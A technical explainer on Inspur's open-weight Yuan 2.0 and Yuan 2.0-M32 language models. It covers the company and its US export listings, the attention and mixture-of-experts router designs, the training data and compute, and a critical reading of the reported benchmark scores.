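# Yuan 2.0 and Yuan 2.0-M32: Inspur's open-weight language models

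## Inspur, Yuan 1.0 and the technical background

Yuan 2.0 and Yuan 2.0-M32 are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. Both come from IEIT Systems, the server business of China's Inspur Group. The company released Yuan 2.0 in November 2023 in three sizes, with 2.1, 51.8 and 102.6 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Yuan 2.0-M32 followed in May 2024 with 40 billion parameters, of which it uses only 3.7 billion for each token. Anyone may download and run the models.

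In *YUAN 2.0*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed the standard form of attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, to strengthen the links between neighbouring words. In *Yuan 2.0-M32*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024) kept that change and added a new way of choosing which parts of the model to run. Shaohua Wu is the first author of both papers and of the 2021 paper on the models' predecessor, Yuan 1.0.

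### The company

Inspur Group, based in Jinan, is the parent of Inspur Electronic Information Industry, a server maker listed in Shenzhen. The server maker's newer English name is IEIT Systems, but its Chinese name has not changed and is usually shortened to 浪潮信息, "Inspur Information". The summary of its 2025 accounts lists Inspur Group, a state-owned entity, as its largest shareholder, with 32.12% (浪潮信息, 2026). Although this is a minority stake, the next largest holder has only 2.40%, and the US government treats the server maker as a subsidiary of the group.

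The company earns almost all of its revenue from hardware. According to 浪潮信息's *2025 年年度报告* (2026), its annual report for 2025, servers brought in 93.82% of that year's revenue of 164.8 billion yuan, and storage and switching equipment another 5.93%. Everything else accounted for 0.25%, so any direct revenue from the models is either tiny or included in the price of servers.

In 浪潮信息's *2024 年年度报告* (2025), the annual report for the year M32 was released, management says its model research aims for more intelligence from less computing power, which should make it easier for other firms to build on generative AI. Management describes the company as a firm supporter of open models and reports that Yuan 2.0 has been downloaded 160,000 times and that developers have built more than 50 applications on it. The company also uses the Yuan models itself, for a programming assistant and a customer-service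 bot. A year later 浪潮信息 added that work on algorithms should spur innovation in computing systems, presumably because engineers who train models learn what the servers have to do well. Management also writes that large models increase demand for computing power. It does not present the free downloads as a way to increase sales, but that argument is easy to infer, since a firm that downloads a free model still needs hardware to run it.

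The US restricts exports to organisations on its Entity List, which the Commerce Department has reasonable cause to link to activities against US national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) added Inspur Group from 2 March 2023, for acquiring and trying to acquire US-origin items in support of China's military modernisation. The bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added six subsidiaries from 25 March 2025, including Inspur Electronic Information (alias IEIT Systems), citing their contribution to supercomputers for military use. Suppliers need a licence to send these companies anything subject to US export rules, including some foreign-made goods. The government applies a presumption of refusal to licences for the group and a policy of refusal to those for the six subsidiaries. Both Yuan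 models came out between the two dates, and neither rule mentions them.

### Yuan 1.0

Yuan 1.0 dates from 2021, when the most reliable way to improve a language model was to make it bigger. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) described it in *YUAN 1.0* as having 245.73 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. They called it the largest "singleton" language model at the time, a term that excludes models that divide their work among many sub-networks.

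The team put much of its effort into preparing the training text. It began with 866,304 gigabytes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A first round of rules, which among other things dropped articles with too little Chinese, cut this to 12,200 gigabytes. Further filters cut it to 4,200 gigabytes. These included a classifier that the team had trained to recognise advertisements and poor writing, and a list of 9,759 sensitive words, which removed whole articles or single paragraphs depending on the word. Adding books, encyclopedias and public datasets brought the corpus to 5.02 terabytes.

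The team trained Yuan 1.0 on 2,128 GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI computation. They divided the model's 76 layers into 38 stages of two layers each, split each stage across 8 GPUs, and ran 7 copies of this arrangement in parallel, for a total of 38 × 8 × 7 GPUs. Each stage has to wait for the one before it, and the paper gives the time lost this way as $(L/l - 1)/m$, where $L/l$ is the number of stages and $m$ is the number of small batches of text that pass through them in one round. For Yuan 1.0 that is 37/480, or about 8%. More stages would have meant more waiting, which is one reason the team preferred wide layers to more layers. The GPUs reached about 45% of their theoretical peak speed.

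Yuan 1.0 was trained on 180 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 0.7 per parameter, which looks low in hindsight. By 2023, Wu and colleagues were citing models such as Meta's LLaMA, which beat GPT-3 with fewer parameters and much more training data.

Most of the tests for Yuan 1.0 were Chinese language exercises, such as sorting news headlines by subject, working out which noun a pronoun refers to, and choosing the idiom that fits a gap. The team was especially interested in zero-shot and few-shot performance, meaning how well a model does when the prompt contains no worked examples or only a handful. It reported record results, and readers found the model's articles hard to tell from human writing. The two main test suites contained no programming or calculation. In the Yuan 2.0 paper, Wu and colleagues conceded that Yuan 1.0 struggled with both, as well as with logic, reasoning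 and deriving formulas. They blamed the training text, which held few examples of logic, so Yuan 2.0's training data include a large amount of code.

### How the models work

A common word is often a single token, while a longer one may break into several: "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

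$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities. The straight line $y = ax + b$ has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and fitting it to data means finding good values for them. Training a language model likewise means finding good values for billions of parameters. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to quality, since Yuan 1.0 has more than twice as many as the largest Yuan 2.0.

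The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network.

Attention moves information between tokens. Take the sentence "The server overheated, so the engineer replaced it." To process "it", the model derives a query from that token and compares it with a key from each token up to that point. The better the match, the larger the weight: perhaps 0.7 for "server", 0.1 for "engineer", and the remaining 0.2 spread over the other words. The model then averages a third set of vectors, the values, using those weights, so that the vector for "it" now carries information about the server. With queries, keys and values in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ for the length of a key, the usual formula is

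$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where softmax turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Nothing in this formula favours a neighbouring word over a distant one. Yuan 2.0's version, Localized Filtering-based Attention (LFA), builds in such a preference by first mixing each token with the two before it.

The feed-forward layer works on one token at a time, with no input from the others. It multiplies the token's vector by learned matrices, with a simple non-linear step in between. In "The capital of France is", attention can gather "capital" and "France" at the last token, and the feed-forward layer can then push that token's vector towards "Paris". (Real models spread this sort of work over many layers.)

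Yuan 1.0 and Yuan 2.0 are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the single feed-forward network in each layer with several, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts and selects a few to process each token. In a layer with four experts, the router might send a token of Python code to experts 1 and 3 and a token of French to experts 2 and 4. The layer then adds the two outputs, giving more weight to the expert with the higher score. Real routing is less tidy than this example, because nobody assigns subjects to the experts and any division of labour emerges in training. M32 has 32 experts per layer and runs two for each token. Its Attention Router lets the scores of different experts influence one another.

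An MoE model therefore has two parameter counts. M32 has 40 billion parameters in total, of which 3.7 billion are active, meaning they take part in processing any one token. M32 uses two of its 32 experts per token, but the active count is higher than a sixteenth of the total, 2.5 billion, because some parts of the model, including attention, run for every token. The published figures imply roughly 38.7 billion parameters in the experts and 1.3 billion elsewhere.

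The amount of arithmetic M32 does depends on its number of active parameters. Wu and colleagues put it at 7.4 billion operations per token, or two per active parameter, so M32 runs at roughly the speed of a small model. But it may use any of its experts for the next token, so all 40 billion parameters must be in memory, where they take up 80 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Test loss measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39. The small trial models in the Yuan 2.0 paper have losses of around 1.25, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 29% for the right token. Lower is better, but a loss that is 3% lower does not mean 3% more correct answers, and two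 losses are comparable only if both models predicted the same text split into the same tokens. Researchers like to use test loss for ablations, experiments that change or remove one component to see what it contributes, because it picks up differences too small to show in an exam score.

Open weights are trained parameters that anyone may download and run. A hospital could run M32 on its own machines so that patient records stay in the building, but it could not rebuild the model without the training data and a great deal of computing power. Inspur prefers the term "open source", and it publishes code along with the parameters. The licence determines what users may do with them.

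### The five benchmarks

Wu and colleagues compared M32 with competing models on five public tests. Scores are percentages of correct answers and can change with the number of worked examples in the prompt.

- HumanEval tests programming: the model completes a function, and automatic checks run the code to see whether it works.
- GSM8K consists of school-level mathematical word problems.
- MATH has 12,500 harder problems from mathematics competitions. Only the final answer counts, and equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 both pass.
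- MMLU covers general knowledge and reasoning, with multiple-choice questions in English on 57 subjects.
- ARC-Challenge is the harder part of a collection of multiple-choice science questions from exams for grades 3 to 9.

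## Yuan 2.0, November 2023: design, training and test scores

Wu and colleagues changed both the architecture and the training text after Yuan 1.0. They based LFA on the idea that words usually depend more on their neighbours than on distant words.

### Localized Filtering-based Attention

LFA adds a step before the model computes queries and keys. Let $x_t$ be the vector for token $t$, a list of $h$ numbers. A convolution is a learned weighted sum over a sliding window, and in LFA the window covers the current token and the one before it:

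$$u_t = A_0x_t + A_1x_{t-1}$$

The learned matrices $A_0$ and $A_1$ also halve the length of the vector to $h/2$. A second convolution, with matrices $B_0$ and $B_1$, works on the output of the first and restores the original length. Substituting one formula into the other (and leaving out constant terms) gives

$$v_t = B_0u_t + B_1u_{t-1} = B_0A_0x_t + (B_0A_1 + B_1A_0)x_{t-1} + B_1A_1x_{t-2}$$

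so two windows of width 2 reach back two tokens. The model then adds $v_t$ to the original $x_t$ and applies RMSNorm, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Queries and keys come from this filtered vector, while values still come from the unfiltered $x_t$. LFA therefore changes the attention weights directly, but not the content that those weights average. The windows never include the next token, because the model could then read the answer it is supposed to predict.

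In the first layer of an ordinary model, the key for "City" in "New York City" is the same as in "Kansas City", apart from its position. With LFA, the key also includes information from "New" and "York", so a later word can find the whole name in that one key. An ordinary model can achieve this too, but it first has to use some of its attention to collect the neighbouring words.

Wu and colleagues tested the design on small models with the same number of layers and the same vector length:

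| Attention | Parameters (millions) | Time per training step (ms) | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 160.3 | 577 | 1.251 |
| With a moving average | 160.6 | 745 | 1.2309 |
| One convolution, width 1 | 163.9 | 596 | 1.2444 |
| One convolution, width 2 | 167.4 | 602 | 1.2194 |
| One convolution, width 3 | 171.0 | 605 | 1.2171 |
| One convolution, width 7 | 185.1 | 621 | 1.2093 |
| Two convolutions, width 2 | 167.4 | 618 | 1.2122 |
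| Two convolutions and RMSNorm (LFA) | 167.4 | 631 | 1.2069 |

The moving average, which comes from an earlier model called Mega, mixes each token with all the previous ones, using weights that shrink exponentially with distance. It cut the loss by 1.6% but made training 29% slower, which the team considered unacceptable for a large model. LFA cut the loss by 3.5%, with 4% more parameters and 9% more training time. This raised the typical probability the model gave the correct token from 28.6% to 29.9%.

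The width-1 convolution is the most informative row because it adds parameters but no information from neighbouring tokens, and it lowered the loss by only 0.0066. Widening the window to two tokens added about as many parameters again and lowered the loss by another 0.025, so most of the benefit seems to come from the neighbouring token. The smaller differences are harder to trust. A pair of width-2 convolutions can't express anything that a single width-3 convolution can't, yet the pair did slightly better. The pair may be easier to train, or the difference may be chance, since there is only one result per design. The test text was also an internal collection of code, although the argument for LFA is about natural language.

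LFA adds more parameters to a large model than the small-model tests suggest. Its two convolutions have $h^2$ weights each, so they add $2h^2$ parameters per layer. The largest Yuan 2.0 has 84 layers and $h = 8192$, so LFA adds 11.3 billion parameters, or 11% of the model. A fair test at that size would give the ordinary model an extra 11 billion parameters elsewhere, but the team reported no such test.

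The Yuan team itself provided more evidence in *YUAN3.0 ULTRA* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), where they removed LFA from an MoE model. The model had about 10 billion parameters, of which 0.52 billion were active, and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The test loss was 1.739 without LFA and 1.661 with it, a reduction of 4.5%. The team was mainly testing whether their method of deleting little-used experts also worked with ordinary attention, but the gap stayed at about 0.08 in all four pruned versions. They did not give the size of the model without LFA. If the filters had the same design as in Yuan 2.0, they would account for some 25 million parameters, about 5% of the active ones, which would again give the model with LFA a slight advantage.

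No outside team seems to have repeated either experiment. There is good outside evidence for the general idea, though. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested "Canon layers", which mix each token with the three before it, in models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on one or two trillion tokens. In every setting, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on an average of 13 benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, the score on MMLU rose from 60.6% to 62.4%, and the model needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach a given MMLU score. (The models with Canon layers also encoded word positions differently, so the layers may not deserve all the credit.)

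Canon layers sit at four points in each layer of the model, while LFA sits only before the queries and keys. They use a single weight for each number in the vector instead of a full matrix, so they add at most 0.15% to a model's parameters. In earlier experiments, Allen-Zhu had found large gains even with fixed random weights. Mixing in neighbouring tokens therefore seems sound, but LFA seems to use more parameters than it needs to do it. The idea was not new in 2023. Allen-Zhu cites Primer, an earlier design that applied short convolutions to queries, keys and values.

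### Training data

Wu and colleagues used hardly any general web text to train Yuan 2.0, whereas Yuan 1.0 was trained mostly on web pages. By their breakdown, the pretraining data is 43% code, 23% books, 17% encyclopedias, 7% scientific papers and 6% mathematics, and the rest is translations, legal and medical texts and text from a question-and-answer site. About a quarter of the code comes with Chinese comments or instructions, many of which the team produced by machine translation. The team removed fiction and ran the remaining books through 25 filters for improper content. To find Chinese mathematics, they searched five years of Common Crawl for pages containing formulas.

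Some of the pretraining data came from another language model, which Wu and colleagues do not name. The team collected 15,000 words on programming, mathematics and related topics from the dictionary of Sogou, a Chinese typing program. It then repeatedly drew two words at random, say "arrays" and "merge", and asked the model to invent a programming task that combined them and to solve it in Python. After discarding duplicates and answers without code, the team was left with 4 million examples, just under 2% of the pretraining data.

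For fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from prompts paired with good answers, the team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to translate English coding instructions into Chinese. A model that the paper doesn't name then generated more tasks from topics in existing collections, including about 2,000 problems from the practice site LeetCode. Several rounds made the tasks more varied, and two more made them harder. Each task came with three to five unit tests, short programs that check whether the code works. If the code failed to compile or passed none of its tests, the team sent it back to the model with the type of error and asked for a better version.

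For mathematics, the team generated step-by-step solutions to existing problems and kept those with correct final answers. It also added 247,000 arithmetic exercises and 2.19 million school exam questions. The chat data is more varied, and its largest category, at 18%, is classical Chinese poetry.

This fine-tuning probably raised the benchmark scores considerably. The coding examples consist of a function name, a description and the code, which is close to the format of HumanEval, and many of the mathematics examples are worked school problems like those in GSM8K. Such preparation is legitimate as long as the test questions are not in the training data. The team removed real college entrance exam questions for this reason, but its description of the coding data includes no similar step for HumanEval.

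### The training budget

Inspur pretrained the 102.6-billion-parameter model on 288 billion tokens, or 2.8 per parameter. That is four times the ratio for Yuan 1.0 but far below the usual recommendation. DeepMind found in its 2022 work on the Chinchilla model that a fixed amount of computation produces the best model at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. For a model as large as Yuan 2.0, this would mean about 2 trillion tokens.

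A common estimate of the arithmetic in training is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to learn from the error:

$$6 \times (102.6\times10^9) \times (288\times10^9) \approx 1.8\times10^{23}$$

The same rule gives $2.7\times10^{23}$ for Yuan 1.0, so the newer model took about a third less computation to train. By the Chinchilla ratio, Yuan 2.0's compute budget would have suited a model of about 38 billion parameters trained on 770 billion tokens. Wu and colleagues cited the Chinchilla result but relied on data quality, pointing to small models that had matched larger ones after training on carefully prepared text.

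Inspur's results suggest that the largest model was too large for the amount of training it received. It has twice as many parameters as the 51.8-billion version and a lower training loss (1.18 against 1.24), but it scored only 0.6 points higher on HumanEval and 0.3 points higher on GSM8K.

### Training over slow links

Yuan 1.0's training used tensor parallelism to split each pipeline stage across 8 GPUs. In this method, several chips share the work of a single layer. They need very fast links because they must repeatedly combine their partial results, both when the model makes a prediction and when it learns from the error. Wu and colleagues calculated that training the largest Yuan 2.0 this way, as efficiently as Yuan 1.0, would require links of 745 GB/s between the chips in a machine.

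Inspur chose not to use tensor parallelism. Each chip processes whole layers and passes only the result to the next stage, so there is much less traffic between chips. Memory is a problem, however, because each stage has to keep intermediate results for every batch that has passed through it and not yet come back for the learning step. The first stage has the most batches outstanding.

The paper illustrates this with 24 layers in 8 stages. If every stage has three layers, the first must store 24 sets of intermediate results and the last only three, and peak memory reaches 78 GB, close to the limit of a GPU. The team instead divided the layers unevenly, as 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 2, which cuts the first stage's memory use to 56 GB. The last stage gets only two layers because it also has to score the whole vocabulary of 134,953 tokens. The team reduced the memory for that step too by calculating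 the loss one block at a time. The uneven division slows the pipeline, because a pipeline moves at the speed of its slowest stage and a stage with four layers takes longer than one with three.

Optimizer parallelism also saves memory. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the model's parameters, stores extra numbers for each parameter, such as running averages of past adjustments. When several copies of a model train side by side, each copy normally stores all of these numbers. With optimizer parallelism, the copies divide them up. This leaves room for more layers on each chip, so the pipeline needs fewer stages.

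Wu and colleagues used formulas to predict how long one training step would take on 96 chips at different link speeds. With the usual method, the predicted time rises from 316 to 584 seconds when the links slow from 400 to 100 GB/s. With their method, it rises only from 238 to 239 seconds, and at 400 GB/s it is 25% shorter than with the usual method. They checked the formula for their method against a real run and found an error of 3.2%.

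These speeds are close to the limits in US export rules. The October 2022 rules restricted sales to China of powerful AI chips that could also exchange data at 600 GB/s or more, and Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 600. In October 2023, a month before Yuan 2.0 came out, the US government dropped link speed as a criterion and tightened the limits on computing power. A method that tolerates slow links would be useful to a Chinese company, particularly one whose parent had been on the Entity List since March. But Wu and colleagues present slow links as a technical problem and do not mention export controls, so the connection is an inference.

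### Test scores

Wu and colleagues reported these results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | HumanEval | GSM8K | Gaokao, multiple choice | Gaokao, fill-in | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuan 2.0, 2.1B | 54.9 | 66.6 | 29.3 | 5.0 | – |
| Yuan 2.0, 51.8B | 66.5 | 76.3 | 37.6 | 12.7 | – |
| Yuan 2.0, 102.6B | 67.1 | 76.6 | 38.7 | 13.5 | 58 |
| Yuan 2.0, 102.6B, self-consistency | 77.4 | 86.2 | 45.5 | 15.2 | – |
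| ChatGPT | 66.8 | 68.6 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 47 | 16.1 | 59 |

The two Gaokao columns cover mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

Self-consistency means producing several answers and selecting one. On HumanEval, the largest Yuan 2.0 model generated its own unit tests, and the team used them to select programs that passed. Self-consistency added 10.3 points on HumanEval and 9.6 on GSM8K. The paper does not give the number of attempts per question, so the extra computation is unknown. The other models in the table were tested without self-consistency, so the fair comparison is with Yuan 2.0's row without it.

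That row is practically a tie with ChatGPT on HumanEval, where the largest Yuan 2.0 solved 110 of the 164 problems. The model card *Yuan2 2B hf*, the page that accompanies the download, gives ChatGPT's score as 66.5% instead of 66.8%. The lower figure is probably right, because it corresponds to 109 problems and no whole number of problems gives 66.8%. The eight-point lead on GSM8K is more convincing. HumanEval scores have risen since then, and the four models that *YUAN3.0 ULTRA* compares on it score between 91% and 97%.

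The Gaokao results are weaker than they look. Guessing among four options would score 25%, and the smallest model barely exceeded that. Even the largest model got fewer than one in seven of the fill-in questions right. Asked for the coefficient of $x^2y^6$ in $(1 - y/x)(x+y)^8$, it answered 28 instead of $-28$ because it included the 28 from multiplying by 1 but left out the $-56$ from multiplying by $-y/x$. Wu and colleagues also print a correct answer, to a question about a tangent line, and praise its reasoning, but the model states the quotient rule for derivatives with the sign reversed and then applies the correct version. They marked only the final answer, which misses mistakes like this.

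### How far the comparisons hold

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the questions in HumanEval, GSM8K and TruthfulQA into Chinese, so none of these results come from the standard English tests. GPT-4 also reworded the HumanEval problems. The originals are unfinished Python functions with a description inside, whereas Yuan 2.0 was given the problem description under a heading, then a set of examples and the start of the code. The rewording may have made some of the problems clearer, and it is closer to the format Yuan 2.0 was trained on.

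The team gave ChatGPT the same translated questions on these three benchmarks, and those are the only direct comparisons. They are useful at least for anyone choosing a model to use in Chinese, though working in Chinese may have put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. ChatGPT's Gaokao scores, all of GPT-4's scores, and the scores of the open models that Yuan 2.0 appears to beat come from other publications. One of those open models, Meta's Llama 2, is listed at 56.8% on GSM8K. The same list has GPT-3.5 at 57.1% and ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 depending on the subscription, at 68.6%. Different versions may explain part of the gap between GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, but that gap is larger than Yuan 2.0's lead over ChatGPT.

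Even with the shared input, TruthfulQA may not be a fair test. The original dataset lists the correct answer first, and in the example that Wu and colleagues print, it is still option A. They do not mention shuffling the options. If they kept the original order, a model that tends to choose A would score well regardless of what the answers say, which might account for some of the strange 24-point gap between Yuan 2.0 and ChatGPT.

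An update in January 2024 raised the smallest model's HumanEval score from 54.9% to 61.5% and its GSM8K score from 66.6% to 70.2%, according to a copy of the project's change log in Trendshift's *base on Yuan 2.0 Large Language Model*. A later update raised them to 62.8% and 77.7%. After this further training, the smallest model scored higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, than the largest model originally had, though the largest has almost 50 times as many parameters.

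## Yuan 2.0-M32, May 2024: the mixture-of-experts model and its router

Wu and colleagues at Inspur based M32 on the design of the company's smallest model, the 2.1-billion-parameter Yuan 2.0, which has 24 layers and represents each token as 2,048 numbers. They replaced the feed-forward network in every layer with 32 experts, kept LFA, and trained the new model from scratch.

If M32 also has 24 layers, each expert has about 50 million parameters. A token passes through two experts per layer, or 48 of the 768 in the whole model. Those 48 hold about 2.4 billion parameters, and the parts that every token uses bring the active total to 3.7 billion.

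### How the router chooses

A classical router learns one vector $w_i$ for each expert, takes its dot product with the token's vector $I$ to get a score, $s_i = w_i \cdot I$, and picks the experts with the highest scores. No expert's score depends on any other expert's vector. Wu and colleagues argue that a router should account for how the experts relate to one another, because the chosen experts work on the token together.

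Their Attention Router gives each expert three numbers instead of one:

$$Q = WI,\qquad K = W'I,\qquad V = W''I,\qquad P = \mathrm{Softmax}(QK^{T})V$$

Each of the three matrices has one row per expert, so $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are each lists of 32 numbers. $QK^T$ is a 32-by-32 grid with $Q_iK_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. After softmax, $P_i$ is the average of the values in $V$, weighted by row $i$. The model runs the two experts with the highest $P$. The formula comes from ordinary attention, but experts take the place of tokens, and the router processes only one token at a time.

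Here is an example with three experts and invented numbers:

| Expert | Q | K | V | Weights on experts 1, 2 and 3 | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 |

The router picks experts 3 and 1. A classical router that used the $Q$ column as its scores would pick 2 and 1.

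All rows share the same $K$ and $V$, so only $Q_i$ differs between their calculations. A larger $Q_i$ shifts the weight towards experts with large keys. In this example those experts have small values (0.2 and 0.4, against 0.9 for expert 2), so experts with a higher $Q$ get a lower $P$. For another token the keys and values would be different, and a high $Q$ might raise $P$. The experts influence one another's scores through these shared keys and values, but the router still scores experts one at a time and does not assess whether a particular pair would work well together.

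The router's two extra matrices, each 32 by 2,048, add only about 131,000 parameters per layer, or some 3 million in a model of 40 billion.

### Evidence for the router

Wu and colleagues compared three routers in models of about 826 million parameters, training each on 30 billion tokens and testing it on another 10 billion. With eight experts, the test loss was 2.117 using a classical router and 2.109 using the Attention Router. The third model followed a DeepSeek design in which some experts process every token. Two experts always ran, and the router chose two more from another 14. This model's loss was also 2.117, and it took 7.35% longer to train, so the team decided against shared experts.

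The Attention Router therefore cut the loss by 0.38%. That raises the typical probability of the correct token from 12.0% to 12.1%.

In the model card, *Yuan2.0-M32*, IEIT Systems claims a much larger gain over a classical router, 3.8% in accuracy. The first version of the paper's abstract, from 28 May 2024, contained the same figure, but Wu and colleagues removed it in a revision dated the next day, which claims only that the router improves accuracy. The figure may have a misplaced decimal point, since their table shows a reduction of 0.38%, but the revised paper doesn't explain the change. Even 0.38% would be a reduction in loss, not a gain in accuracy. The team published no benchmark scores for a model with a classical router.

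The small improvement may still be real. The two models differ in size by only 0.02%, so extra parameters are a much less likely explanation here than they were for LFA. But there is only one result per router, and a difference of 0.008 could come from the random starting values. The experiment also does not show that relations between experts caused the improvement. The Attention Router is a non-linear function of the token, unlike the scores in a classical router. This could explain the improvement instead, and the team did not test another non-linear router.

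Outside researchers have tested other routers that borrow from attention, but their results are weak evidence about M32's. Harvey, Weale and Yilmaz (2025) compared six designs in *Optimizing MoE Routers*. Their attention router turns the token into a query and compares it with a learned key for each expert. Multiplying out their formula gives a score that is linear in the token, so the design is close to a classical router computed in two steps and lacks the interaction between experts in M32's router. Processing a token took 0.29 milliseconds with their attention router and 0.07 with a linear one. They also put both routers into an existing MoE model and fine-tuned it for 50 steps on 100 lines of Shakespeare. The loss fell more slowly with the attention router, which they took as a sign of less memorisation, but they had no separate test text to check this.

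Rodriguez and Mendoza (2025), in *LogitRouter*, describe a router that chooses experts for each token partly from its scores for other tokens. They added it to two versions of OLMoE, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained only the router. To isolate the effect of the design, they gave the original routers the same extra training. In eight comparisons on knowledge and reasoning tests, the new router did better in five, worse in two and the same in one. The differences ranged from −0.4 to +1.6 percentage points and averaged about +0.4. This is mildly encouraging for more elaborate routers in general, but LogitRouter applies attention between tokens rather than between experts, as M32 does.

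The simple router design is still the norm. *Attention-Aware Routing* (2026), which proposes feeding recent attention weights into the router, describes the standard router as a linear projection of the token's vector.

### The number of experts

A separate experiment supports the rest of the design more strongly. Wu and colleagues trained models with 8, 16 and 32 experts on 50 billion tokens each. All the experts were the same size and two ran per token, so computation hardly changed.

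| Experts per layer | Test loss | Reduction from 8 experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1.820 | – |
| 16 | 1.787 | 1.8% |
| 32 | 1.754 | 3.6% |

Each doubling of the number of experts lowered the loss by 0.033, about four times the difference between the routers. The 8-expert loss is far below the 2.109 in the router experiment, probably because the models or the test text were different, so the comparison is only rough. The benefit showed no sign of levelling off at 32 experts, and the team did not report a test with 64.

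More experts take more memory. With 8 experts per layer, M32 would have about 11 billion parameters instead of 40 billion.

### Training data and long texts

M32 was pretrained on 2,000 billion tokens, seven times as many as the largest Yuan 2.0 model. The team drew them from 44 datasets containing more than 3,400 billion tokens, weighting each category by its quality and size. Code makes up 47.5% of the mix, much of it from the public Stack v2 collection, with the comments translated into Chinese. Web pages, almost absent from Yuan 2.0's training data, are back, at 25.2%. Books account for 6.4% and mathematics for 6.36%. The shares published in the paper add up to only about 90.5%, and the rest is unexplained.

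For fine-tuning, the team expanded the Yuan 2.0 data. About 30% of the coding instructions are now in English. The team also added mathematics problems whose solutions are short Python programs, so that the model can set up a calculation and let Python do the arithmetic.

Fine-tuning also extended the length of text the model can handle from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. M32 keeps track of word order by rotating the numbers in its queries and keys, by angles that depend on a token's position. Longer texts would produce angles that the model never met in pretraining, so the team slowed the rotations by raising a constant, the base, from 10,000 to

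$$10{,}000 \times 4^{128/126} \approx 40{,}890$$

where 4 is the increase in length and 128 is the number of dimensions in the rotation. They tried nine other bases, from 40,000 to 10.24 million, on a test of finding a fact hidden in a long text, and reported that 40,890 worked better.

### What M32 costs to train and run

By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only active parameters, pretraining took

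$$6 \times (3.7\times10^{9}) \times (2\times10^{12}) \approx 4.4\times10^{22}$$

operations. That is a quarter of the estimate for the 102.6-billion-parameter Yuan 2.0, despite the much larger amount of text.

Wu and colleagues write in the abstract that M32 needs 9.25% of the training computation of a dense model of the same size, but in the introduction they give the figure as 1/16, or 6.25%. The first is 3.7 billion active parameters divided by 40 billion. The second matches two experts out of 32 and ignores the parts that run for every token, so 9.25% is the better figure. Both comparisons slightly overstate M32's advantage. A dense model with 40 billion parameters would probably be more capable after the same training, because it would apply all of them to every token.

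Llama 3 70B, a dense model that Meta released in April 2024, needs 140 billion operations (140 GFLOPs) to process a token, about 19 times M32's 7.4 billion. These figures are estimates from parameter counts, and they leave out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The paper doesn't report any speed measurements.

The saving in memory is much smaller. All 40 billion parameters must be loaded, so M32 takes up 80 GB, compared with 140 GB for Llama 3 70B. Two compressed versions followed in June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's page, *Yuan2.0-M32*. One stores each parameter in 8 bits and the other in 4, which should reduce the memory needed to roughly 40 GB and 20 GB. Inspur says the 8-bit version loses no accuracy.

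Serving many people at once also reduces the advantage. A chip generating text for one user reads only two experts per layer for each token. If 32 users need a token at the same moment and the router spreads the work evenly, the chip has to read about 87% of the experts in each layer. The arithmetic per token stays low, but the chip has to move far more data. The router may not spread the work evenly, though. Some MoE models send most tokens to a few experts, and the team published no figures on how M32 divides the work.

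### Scores

Wu and colleagues reported these results. The last column is a new calculation from their scores.

| Model | Active / total parameters (billions) | HumanEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Mean of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuan 2.0-M32 | 3.7 / 40 | 74.4 | 92.7 | 55.9 | 72.2 | 95.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 / 70 | 81.7 | 93.0 | 50.4 | 80.3 | 93.3 | 79.7 |
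| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 / 236 | 81.1 | 92.2 | 53.9 | 77.8 | 92.3 | 79.5 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 39 / 141 | 45.1 | 78.6 | 41.8 | 77.8 | 91.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 / 8 | 62.2 | 79.6 | 30.0 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 / 3.8 | 58.5 | 82.5 | – | 68.8 | 84.9 | – |

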